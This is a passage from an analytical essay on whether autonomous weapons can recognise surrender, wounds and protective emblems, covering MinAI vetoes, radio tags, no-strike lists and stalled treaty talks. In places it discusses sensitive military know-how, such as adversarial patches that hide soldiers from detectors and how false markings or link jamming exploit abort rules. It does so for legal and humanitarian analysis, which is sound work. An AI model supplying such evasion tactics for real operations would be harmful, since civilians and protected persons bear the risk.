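Sparrow also points out that a drone can't take prisoners, a problem that better vision would not solve. He thinks soldiers who surrender to a drone may be entitled to rejoin the fight if nobody collects them within a reasonable time. Their enemies might then regard every surrender to a machine as a trick. Some argue instead that soldiers can surrender only when someone is there to take control of them. In that case nobody could surrender to an autonomous weapon, which Sparrow thinks would make such weapons unethical in many roles.

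Sparrow discusses three standards for how reliable recognition would have to be, without choosing between them. The lowest is the actual performance of soldiers, who are sometimes careless. A stricter standard is what we can reasonably expect of soldiers who make a proper effort, and the strictest is near-perfect recognition. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths should accept machines as soon as they outperform real soldiers, but there is reason to demand more if each surrendering soldier has a right to be spared.

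A weapon's inability to notice surrender is also a more serious defect when its targets have more time to surrender. They have plenty of opportunity while a munition loiters for an hour, but little when a missile, much like a shell, arrives seconds after launch.

Sparrow also considers ways around the problem. A human could approve attacks, but would have to approve every one, because the dangerous error is overlooking a surrender. This would also fail whenever the radio link did. Military units could carry "surrender beacons", though Sparrow thinks these would not entirely solve the problem. With beacons, software might not need to interpret gestures, but an unconscious soldier can't switch one on. If one soldier in a group of ten does so, the signal doesn't show whether the other nine have surrendered. A commander determined to fight on may also refuse to issue beacons.

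### Reading posture from the air

Hinck and colleagues propose that weapons should recognise protected people by their condition rather than by a sign they carry. Developers would collect colour and thermal footage of people in battle, label each person as protected or not, and train a small network on the labelled footage. When it recognised a protected person, the weapon would either refer the decision to an operator or abort the attack.

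The 2023 paper suggests using pose estimation, in which software locates joints such as the shoulders, elbows and knees and classifies the posture they form. Existing systems would need new categories for the wounded and the surrendering. The paper reports no trained network and no test.

Its example images, taken from drone videos on YouTube, show how hard the task would be. Some are of wounded or dead soldiers, and others are of soldiers hiding. Hinck and colleagues stress that soldiers lying in ambush are not protected, but both groups may lie motionless on the ground, so posture can't reliably separate them. Blood or a missing weapon might help. A long period without movement might too, although a patient sniper also stays still.

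Labelling is also a problem because a person who watches the whole video may rely on later events to tell that a soldier was wounded, whereas the weapon has to decide from the images so far. Many public clips exist because a drone pilot attacked someone and an army wanted to publicise the attack, so they are unlikely to be a fair sample of wounded soldiers and probably include few who were not attacked.

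Raised hands should be easier to recognise, at least from the side. At 100 metres, each pixel of the camera in the earlier example covers 2.7 centimetres, so a forearm about 10 centimetres thick spans nearly four pixels. From directly above, arms held straight up add little to the outline of the head and shoulders. A munition diving on a surrendering soldier would therefore view the gesture from one of the worst angles.

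### Surrenders in Ukraine

Soldiers have surrendered to drones, but in the best-documented case people were watching through the camera. In 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that a Russian soldier near Bakhmut had used gestures to plead with the operators of a Ukrainian drone. They decided to spare him, dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and led him to Ukrainian positions. He had no agreed signal for surrender and survived because people understood his gestures.

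*Nächste Demütigung für Wladimir Putin*, an article on the German website News.de, reports that Russian soldiers have apparently been surrendering to Ukrainian drones, which Ukraine uses to break their morale. Such reports are weak evidence about autonomous weapons because most drones at the front have pilots.

Kottasová and Vlasova (2026), in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, report that in a larger operation in the Donbas, Ukraine dropped ground robots with heavy guns more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines. Kyiv says the operation, which also used armoured carriers full of explosives, led to the capture of over 250 soldiers. Operators controlled the robots from command centres, and a video shows Ukrainian soldiers guarding the prisoners. Some prisoners say they had run out of food and were eating bark and grass. CNN could not verify the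 video or the Ukrainian account. Even if the account is accurate, people operated the robots and took the prisoners, so software did not have to recognise a surrender.

### Radio tags on rifles

Hinck and colleagues propose tagging all hand-held weapons so that munitions spare anyone without a tag. This is a good default because it matches the legal presumption that an unidentified person is a civilian. It would also protect unarmed soldiers who are wounded or have surrendered, without requiring the munition to interpret their posture.

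The proposal requires all manufacturers of hand-held weapons to fit tags that work on an agreed frequency, and owners to add tags to all existing weapons. Both conditions would be very hard to meet. The Small Arms Survey, a research centre in Geneva, estimated in 2018 that armed forces held about 133 million firearms and civilians another 857 million. Armed groups that buy old rifles on the black market would have little reason to tag them.

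Governments would have little reason to be the first to tag their rifles. Suppose one army tags its rifles and programs its munitions to spare people without tags, while its enemy does neither. The first army's munitions would not attack the enemy's infantry, and the enemy could use tag readers to find the first army's soldiers. Mutual compliance would be unstable, because each side could protect its own troops by removing their tags before an attack. A treaty could prohibit removal, but a munition that detects no tag can't distinguish a soldier with an untagged rifle from an unarmed civilian.

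A tag also marks the weapon, not the person. If a wounded soldier's rifle lies beside him, he still appears armed, so his comrades would have to carry it away to protect him. A medic who collected the rifles of the wounded would give off several signals at once. A family with a soldier's abandoned rifle in the house would become a target without knowing it.

Simple readers detect that a tag is in range but not exactly where it is. A range of 100 metres covers a circle of 0.031 square kilometres, which would contain about 310 people in a town with 10,000 people per square kilometre. The signal alone would not show which of them was holding the weapon. Directional antennas could narrow down the location, but two people standing next to each other would still be hard to tell apart.

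Hinck and colleagues suggest that software could use the tags' movements to distinguish injured soldiers from active ones. They cite a study in which a system used radio tags to detect unusual behaviour among elderly people at home, after first learning each person's normal routine. A soldier under fire has no comparable routine, and a rifle that has stopped moving may belong to someone wounded, asleep or taking aim.

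### Taking off the uniform

If munitions attack people in uniform, soldiers have a strong reason to stop wearing it. Suppose 50 soldiers occupy a town with 500 civilian men. While the soldiers wear uniform, a profile based on clothing could in principle pick out only them. If half of them change into civilian clothes, the profile misses those 25. Their enemy may then widen it to include all men, which would add the 25 soldiers and all 500 civilians. The wider profile would be plainly unlawful, but the enemy would be more tempted to use it because soldiers had changed clothes.

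Clothing that defeats detectors lets soldiers hide without looking like civilians. Writing for the Lieber Institute, Kwik describes soldiers who sew patterned patches to their uniforms so that an autonomous tank doesn't detect them, then walk up and capture it. He also shows a T-shirt that hides its wearer from a detector as long as the whole pattern is visible. Chen and colleagues tested foil patches on people and found a similar effect on thermal detectors, though only at short range.

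Such patches are compatible with soldiers' duty to distinguish themselves from civilians, because a human enemy can still see the uniform, but they may shift risk to civilians. An army whose detector no longer recognises uniforms could retrain it or fall back on cruder cues such as body heat and location, which civilians share with soldiers.

Once enough soldiers wear the same patch to hide from drones, a detector can learn through retraining to treat its pattern as part of the uniform. A civilian who bought a shirt with that pattern, also to hide from drones, would then be wearing a cue for attack.

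### Should the law allow weapons that target people?

The ICRC's main argument for prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people is that the user judges legality at activation, but a soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds. A tank, by contrast, remains a military target throughout the weapon's flight. The ICRC also points out that most states have already banned anti-personnel mines because of experience with their indiscriminate effects, and it thinks a ban would work best before armies develop other weapons of this type.

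The ICRC also argues that weapons unable to recognise surrender or wounds, particularly in swarms, could break the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Suppose a swarm attacks 100 soldiers in a trench, and its first strikes kill 10 and wound 20 so badly that they can't fight. If the wounded still match the target profile, they make up 20 of the 90 remaining targets, so about 22 per cent of the next strikes would hit people whom the law protects, and that share would rise as the attack went on.

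Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that the objection is too general. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) defends them against the charge that they miss the subtle cues of surrender and civilian status, and describes them as a step towards less brutal warfare. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that a weapon's reliability depends on the task, the surroundings and the user. For example, if a missile that homes in on radar signals hits a civilian transmitter, the fault lies with the people who fired it where such transmitters were operating.

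The same article offers a narrow case for targeting people. In its example, an army sends an autonomous weapon to clear an enemy trench, a purely military position, and limits the attack to that place and a short period. Gunners may shell such a trench without reassessing each soldier between shells, so the article concludes that drones may arguably clear it too.

The comparison with artillery works for civilians, since there are probably none in the trench, but it is weaker for the soldiers inside. A gunner several kilometres away can't see a soldier raise his hands, but the drone's camera may record it clearly. Article 41 protects anyone who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as hors de combat, and an army that has such an image but no software to interpret it can hardly claim to be in the gunner's position. If an observer saw the whole trench surrender, the gunners would have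 to stop, so a drone that can't be stopped would be worse than artillery.

Trabucco and Heller suggest limiting autonomous weapons to categories that are targetable "without question", which they think would essentially guarantee compliance with the principle of distinction. The limit might come close to guaranteeing this for warships and radars, but it is hard to name a category of people that qualifies, since any soldier can be wounded or surrender. Taken literally, their proposal would permit much the same weapons as the ICRC's.

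A profile based on conduct would be easier to justify than one based on clothing. Sparrow discusses John Canning's proposal that weapons be allowed to attack only forces that are firing. Soldiers who are firing have not surrendered, and most wounded soldiers, medics and journalists would not be firing. The weapon would still need to check just before striking that its target was still firing, and it could kill a medic who was defending a patient. Sparrow objects on military rather than humanitarian grounds, arguing that enemy troops would learn to stop shooting whenever the weapon was near. He concedes that a weapon that stops enemy fire just by loitering would be useful, though it would not do everything armies want.

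Limits on where a system may attack can also shift the burden of proof to the people there. An army might declare an area closed, tell civilians to leave and treat everyone who remains as a target. Article 36 warns that people inside would then have to show that they were protected, although the law requires the attacker to establish that they are not. An elderly man who stayed because he couldn't walk to the bus would have no uniform to remove or emblem to display to show that he was protected.

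## What a weapon should do when it detects a marking

Detecting a red cross affects an attack only if the weapon's software links the detection to an action. Designers have four main options: the weapon can abort the attack by itself, refer the case to a person, lower the target's score, or continue while warning its operator. The designers' choice largely determines *a* in the four-step chain, the chance that a weapon holds fire once it has accepted a marking as genuine.

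### Four possible responses

The munition in the earlier examples dives at 50 metres per second and can detect a small cross from about 600 metres, 12 seconds before impact. The table shows how it would behave under each option when something goes wrong.

| Response | The radio link fails | The marking is false | Detection comes in the last second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort automatically | No effect | The enemy vehicle escapes | The weapon can still swerve and switch off its warhead |
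| Refer to a person | The outcome depends on the default, hold or strike | A person may notice the deception | Nobody can answer in time, so the default applies |
| Lower the target's score | No effect | The enemy vehicle escapes if its score falls below the threshold | Helps only if the software keeps recalculating during the dive |
| Warn the operator | Nobody receives the warning and the attack continues | The operator can ignore the warning | The warning comes too late |

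An automatic abort is the only response that is both fast and independent of a radio link. Swerving may not be enough, though. At the turning rate in the earlier example, a munition that starts to turn one second before impact passes only about 9 metres from its aim point, so it should switch off the warhead as well. Suppose it weighs 10 kilograms and carries 3 kilograms of TNT. If it hits the ambulance without exploding, the energy of the impact is

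½ × 10 × 50² = 12,500 joules

or about a thousandth of the energy in the explosive. That could still kill someone, but it would probably not destroy the ambulance.

The weapon also has to keep a record of the aborted attack. A loitering munition that resumes its search may find the same ambulance again from an angle where mud covers the cross. If the detector recognises the cross on 95 per cent of passes, and the passes are independent, the chance of recognising it on ten passes in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent.

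Referring the decision to an operator is the best response to a false marking, because a person may notice the machine gun under the painted cross. But in the 25 seconds allowed earlier for an alert and an operator's answer, the munition covers 1,250 metres, twice the distance at which it can first make out the cross. It would have to break off its dive and circle while it waited, which a shell can't do. Designers must also decide what happens if no answer comes. If the default is to strike, jamming the link removes the protection. If the default is to hold fire, jamming has the same effect as an automatic abort.

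Lowering a vehicle's target score when the weapon detects an emblem works worst for the vehicles that most need the emblem, because they look most like military targets. Suppose the munition attacks anything that scores at least 0.80 as a troop carrier, and the software subtracts a fifth of the detector's confidence in a cross. An armoured ambulance built on a troop carrier's hull might score 0.95. If the detector reports a cross with a confidence of 0.7, the score falls by 0.14 to 0.81 and the munition attacks. A heavier penalty would save this ambulance, but a penalty large enough to outweigh every possible match would be the same as an automatic abort.

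The safest rule is that an autonomous weapon should abort its attack when it detects a marking, then refer the decision to a person if it has a communications link and enough fuel to circle. But a marking that automatically stops an attack is more useful to cheats, and widespread cheating makes armies less willing to honour it.

### An experiment with labels

A warning helps only if the operator acts on it. Boshuijzen-Van Burken and colleagues tested how on-screen labels affect decisions to shoot. They recruited trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, 54 in August 2024 and another 27 in September. Each played a gunner using a remote-controlled weapon to protect colleagues on foot, and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds each.

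In one set of clips, a person in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or a woman walked past with a gun or a phone. Each clip had either no label or a correct or wrong label in the style of Athena AI's software. The right decision was to shoot anyone who produced a weapon and nobody else.

The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether the cadets decided correctly. The researchers suspected that the first round's clips were too clear for anyone to need labels, so they darkened and blurred the clips for the second round. Correct decisions fell from 77.6 to 69.4 per cent, but the labels still made no significant difference.

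The object in the person's hands mattered far more. In the clear clips, the researchers' model gives a 94 per cent chance of a correct decision when a person in military clothing has a rifle and a wrong label. With a camera instead of a rifle, the chance is 32 per cent, so about two-thirds of the cadets would have shot. In the blurred clips, the chance with a camera is 20 per cent. The camera's unusual shape probably explains many of these errors.

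Boshuijzen-Van Burken and colleagues conclude that the cadets hesitated to shoot, because the success rate in the clear clips was 96.1 per cent for withholding fire and 68.9 per cent for shooting. They probably misread their own data. The design was balanced, so about half the clips showed a weapon. If the percentages described how often cadets were right in clips without and with a weapon, respectively, the overall success rate would be about 82.5 per cent, but it was 77.6 per cent. The numbers do fit if 96.1 per cent of the decisions to withhold fire and 68.9 per cent of the decisions to shoot were correct. In that case the cadets fired in about 68 per cent of the clips and shot roughly four in ten of the unarmed people.

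The finding about labels also has limits. Half of the labels were wrong, so they were no more reliable than a coin toss, and the cadets were right to ignore them. Many said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake. The researchers suggest making the labels 80 per cent reliable in future experiments. The samples were also so small that the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect. In the blurred clips with the rifle and camera, the model's estimate of correct decisions was 87 per cent with a wrong label and 70 per cent with none, but the difference was not statistically significant.

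No clip contained a protective emblem. Operators might well respond to a reliable "red cross" label, especially if it pointed out a cross they couldn't see. Until somebody tests that, an army has little reason to rely on warnings alone.

### The MinAI proposal

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a kind of automatic abort that they call minimally-just AI, or MinAI. People choose a target in the usual way and send the weapon to it. The software can't pick a different target, but it aborts the attack if it detects a protected symbol, a protected place or a sign of surrender that the planners did not expect. It also keeps a log for later review.

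They contrast this with "MaxAI", software that reasons about everything an attacker may lawfully do, including whether civilian harm would be excessive. The most advanced attempt at MaxAI they know of is the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor". They argue that MinAI needs much less interpretation, which leaves fewer opportunities for fatal errors.

The veto applies only to unexpected markings, so staff can prevent some false markings from triggering it. If they already know that an ammunition depot displays a fake cross, they can list that cross as expected. Staff could abuse this by listing a real hospital's cross as expected, though the records should show who did so.

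Devitt and colleagues, who include Scholz, list the eight possible combinations of what the target really is, what the operator perceives and what the machine perceives. The attack goes ahead only if neither the operator nor the machine perceives protection. Suppose the operator overlooks 10 per cent of protected sites and the machine, independently, overlooks 20 per cent. Together they overlook

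0.1 × 0.2 = 2 per cent

If either the operator or the machine can stop an attack, their false alarms add up. If the operator wrongly identifies 3 per cent of lawful targets as protected and the machine 1 per cent, the army withholds nearly 4 per cent of its lawful attacks.

Devitt and colleagues describe this as a safety net that takes nothing away from what a person would do. That is true only if people stay as careful as before. Boshuijzen-Van Burken and colleagues warn of "omission errors", in which an operator fails to act because the system gave no alert. If operators relied on the machine so much that they overlooked half of the protected sites, the combined figure would return to 10 per cent, with no benefit left.

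An autonomous weapon has no operator looking at the target just before the strike, so no one would catch the 20 per cent of markings that the machine misses. The weapon also can't tell expected markings from unexpected ones unless someone has examined the area beforehand, so in most cases every cross it detects would have to trigger the veto.

### Does a veto make other harm look acceptable?

Galliott and Scholz present MinAI partly as an argument against banning AI in weapons, since a ban might prevent the development of software that saves lives. One objection is that an army could advertise its emblem detector as proof that a weapon is lawful, even though the weapon might avoid everything marked with a red cross and still kill a family in an unmarked car.

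The objection fits the ICRC's view that a technical feature does not by itself satisfy the duty of precaution. The ICRC adds that an attacker who chooses an autonomous weapon isn't excused from precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. If the user can't predict what the weapon will strike, adding an emblem detector doesn't solve that problem.

For this reason, a veto should not replace regulation, but it is still worth including. The same software could be used in a guided bomb whose target a person has chosen, which the ICRC's proposed prohibitions would not cover. Galliott and Scholz interpret the campaign against killer robots as a call for a complete ban on AI in weapons, which exaggerates the conflict between regulation and a veto. States could restrict autonomous weapons and still require emblem detectors in the weapons they keep.

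### When the detector finds no marking

A veto should only remove targets. If the detector finds no marking, the attacker still needs independent grounds for believing that the object is a lawful target. The law requires this because protection doesn't depend on the emblem, and the statistics show that a negative result is weak evidence that an object is unprotected.

In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 armoured vehicles are ambulances, and the detector finds 95 per cent of visible crosses and wrongly reports one on 1 per cent of other vehicles. If 15 of the ambulances have covered their crosses, the detector will report no cross on about 985 vehicles, about 15 of which are ambulances. A report of no cross therefore lowers the chance that a vehicle is an ambulance only from 2 per cent to about 1.5 per cent.

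Designers could break this rule by accident if they let the detector adjust the target's score. By the laws of probability, if finding a cross makes a vehicle less likely to be a lawful target, finding none must make it slightly more likely. Software that learns its scores from data will therefore tend to raise the score of unmarked vehicles, which could push a doubtful one over the threshold. To prevent this, engineers can keep the detector separate from the score and use its output only to stop an attack.

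An operator's screen can accurately display "No emblem detected", but "clear" or a green light would encourage the operator to treat a failed search as approval.

### Doubt about civilian status

Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat them as one. Under Article 52, an attacker in doubt must presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or school, is not contributing to military action. Neither article sets a percentage for how much doubt triggers the presumption, and the ICRC explains that attackers have to assess whether the particular situation offers enough indications to justify an attack.

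A programmer could set a confidence threshold, for example by requiring a score of 0.99 before an attack. But the score mostly reflects how closely an object resembles the training images. A network trained to recognize only tanks and trucks may label a combine harvester "tank" with high confidence, because "combine harvester" is not among its options. The legal doubt may also concern something the camera can't record, such as whether the people sleeping inside a school are pupils or soldiers.

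Software can follow a cruder rule and ignore everything except objects that are military by nature. That would spare the school but not an armoured ambulance. Article 52's presumption doesn't protect the ambulance either, because an army vehicle is not normally a civilian object, so the ambulance depends on its special protection as a medical transport.

### When a hospital loses its protection

Under the Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I, a medical unit loses that special protection only if people use it to commit acts harmful to the enemy that fall outside its humanitarian duties. Examples include firing at the enemy from a hospital window to help an attack and storing ammunition for combat troops in the basement. A unit doesn't lose protection because it has guards with light weapons, wounded soldiers, or rifles that staff have taken from those soldiers.

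Even then, the attacker must first give a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and may attack only if the warning goes unheeded. The US Defense Department holds that troops under heavy fire from a hospital may defend themselves without waiting. An attacker must still weigh the likely harm to patients.

Software could detect a muzzle flash at a hospital window, but it would have much more trouble distinguishing a guard defending patients from a sniper attacking troops. It also can't determine whether anyone has given a warning unless a person enters that information. People therefore have to decide whether protection has ended. A commander could enter the hospital's position and the time the warning expires, and the veto would stay in force until then, whatever the camera recorded.

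Launching a munition before a warning expires is risky because the commander may need to call it off. Suppose a commander warns fighters at a marked site at 14:00, the warning expires at 16:00, and the commander launches a munition at 15:30 so that it will be overhead by then. If the fighters leave at 15:50, the commander must call the munition off, which is impossible if the communications link has failed. It would be safer to launch only after the deadline, once someone has checked that the harmful acts are continuing.

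### Notified coordinates and no-strike lists

Armies can also avoid attacking a hospital if they know where it is. Just Security's *Humanitarian Notification in Gaza is Broken* distinguishes notification systems from no-strike lists, which people often confuse. In a notification system, aid organisations tell the warring parties about their buildings, staff and planned movements. A no-strike list is an army's own record of places it must not attack, which may include museums and mosques as well as notified sites. Coordinates work in the dark and under cloud, but only if they are correct, up to date and available to whoever is about to fire.

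That last condition failed in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015, when an American gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list. According to the American military investigation, the crew had taken off early for an urgent mission without loading the list, and their data link failed in flight. Their intended target was a government building that the Taliban had reportedly taken, but the coordinates they had for it led the aircraft's sensors to an open field. The crew then picked a large building nearby that seemed to match the description. They radioed its coordinates to a headquarters that did have the list, but nobody there realised in time that it was the hospital.

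Devitt and colleagues write that the hospital displayed a red crescent. That is doubtful, since Doctors Without Borders normally uses its own logo and the investigation found no recognised medical emblem that the crew could readily have seen at night. A better emblem detector would probably not have helped, but an automatic check of the coordinates might have. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* uses the case to argue for drones with such checks built in. Afterwards, American forces took the simpler step of loading the list onto aircraft in advance.

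In Gaza, notification has failed to protect sites even when the army had clearly received their coordinates. On 1 February 2024, Israeli tank fire hit a building that housed Doctors Without Borders staff and their families, killing two people and injuring seven. The charity had notified the army of the location, and the army had confirmed the coordinates. On 8 March, an airstrike killed an employee of the aid group ANERA at home, although ANERA had notified the army of that building too. By the time Just Security's article appeared, reporters and human rights researchers had identified eight such incidents in addition to the attack on the World Central Kitchen convoy, which had kept to its agreed route. We can't calculate a failure rate from these cases because nobody has published a full count of notified sites and the attacks on them.

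In Syria, journalists found that Russian or Syrian forces had struck 27 of 182 sites that had reportedly sent in their coordinates, about 15 per cent, within eight months. Many people believe that the attacks were deliberate, in which case notification may have given the attackers a list of targets. But without the rate for similar sites that had not sent in their coordinates, we can't tell whether notification made a site more likely to be struck. In Yemen, field commanders in the Saudi-led coalition "routinely failed to consult" the information before approving attacks.

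Markings and lists fail for partly different reasons, so a weapon that checks both should do better. If the detector recognises 60 per cent of marked hospitals and the stored list covers 80 per cent, and the two are independent, both fail for

0.4 × 0.2 = 8 per cent

of hospitals. The list adds almost nothing for a moving ambulance.

### Who could require recognition?

The Just Security article that proposed pass/fail tests for emblem recognition argues that existing law already requires something like them. It relies on the duty to take all feasible precautions in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I and the matching customary rules. The wording of Article 57 supports this argument, because it requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not "subject to special protection", a phrase that covers military ambulances as well as civilian hospitals. Attackers must also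 cancel an attack if such protection becomes apparent.

Whether emblem recognition is feasible depends on the weapon. If a munition already has a camera and a processor, adding a detector mostly means adding software, so an army would struggle to justify calling it infeasible. Feasibility is harder to argue for an artillery shell without a camera, which would also need new hardware. Feasibility also depends on military considerations, so a detector that caused many false vetoes might not count as feasible. The ICRC adds that technical features are relevant when a commander chooses between autonomous weapons, which suggests that, if two munitions are otherwise equal, the commander should use the one that can recognise emblems.

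*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that critics of autonomous weapons misunderstand the principle of distinction, which prohibits directing attacks at civilians and attacking indiscriminately. On that view, a weapon isn't unlawful just because it sometimes fails to detect a cross. That may be right, but the duty of precaution is a separate rule.

Weapons reviews under Article 36 of the protocol are another possible route. Galliott and Scholz want these reviews to include a standard for recognising protected objects, and suggest that states share software and data to reduce the cost. They also point out that adding MinAI to an existing weapon changes how it works and so requires a new review. The ICRC would require a new review whenever machine learning alters how a weapon selects or engages targets. An army that retrained its emblem detector every few weeks would therefore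 need very fast reviews.

A review is unlikely to require every weapon to recognise protective markings. The reviewer asks whether a weapon's normal or expected use would be lawful, and a missile that attacks only warships at sea could pass without being able to recognise a field hospital. But the reviewer could approve a loitering munition on the condition that nobody uses it near medical units until it has a working detector.

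The US Defense Department sets its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09. Just Security reports that the directive requires a legal review when the department buys or modifies such a weapon, and human judgement over the use of force. The directive lacks a requirement to recognise humanitarian actors, which the department could add without waiting for Congress or a treaty.

An international requirement looks further away. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty framework that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists two five-day sessions of the convention's expert group in 2026, one in March and one around the start of September. The group adopted its final report by consensus,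 according to a United Nations transcript. In another transcript, Türkiye insists that the report's references to human judgement and control set no new legal standards.

The treaty's review conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 countries will continue talking until 2028.

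Emblem recognition seems to have had little place in these talks. The experts' working draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens by defining an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The definition doesn't mention protective markings. More surprisingly, the ICRC's list of rules for a treaty doesn't include emblem recognition either. Besides its limits on targets, the ICRC asks for human supervision, a ban on unpredictable weapons, and limits on duration, area and scale, but none of these would enable a weapon to tell an armoured ambulance from a troop carrier.
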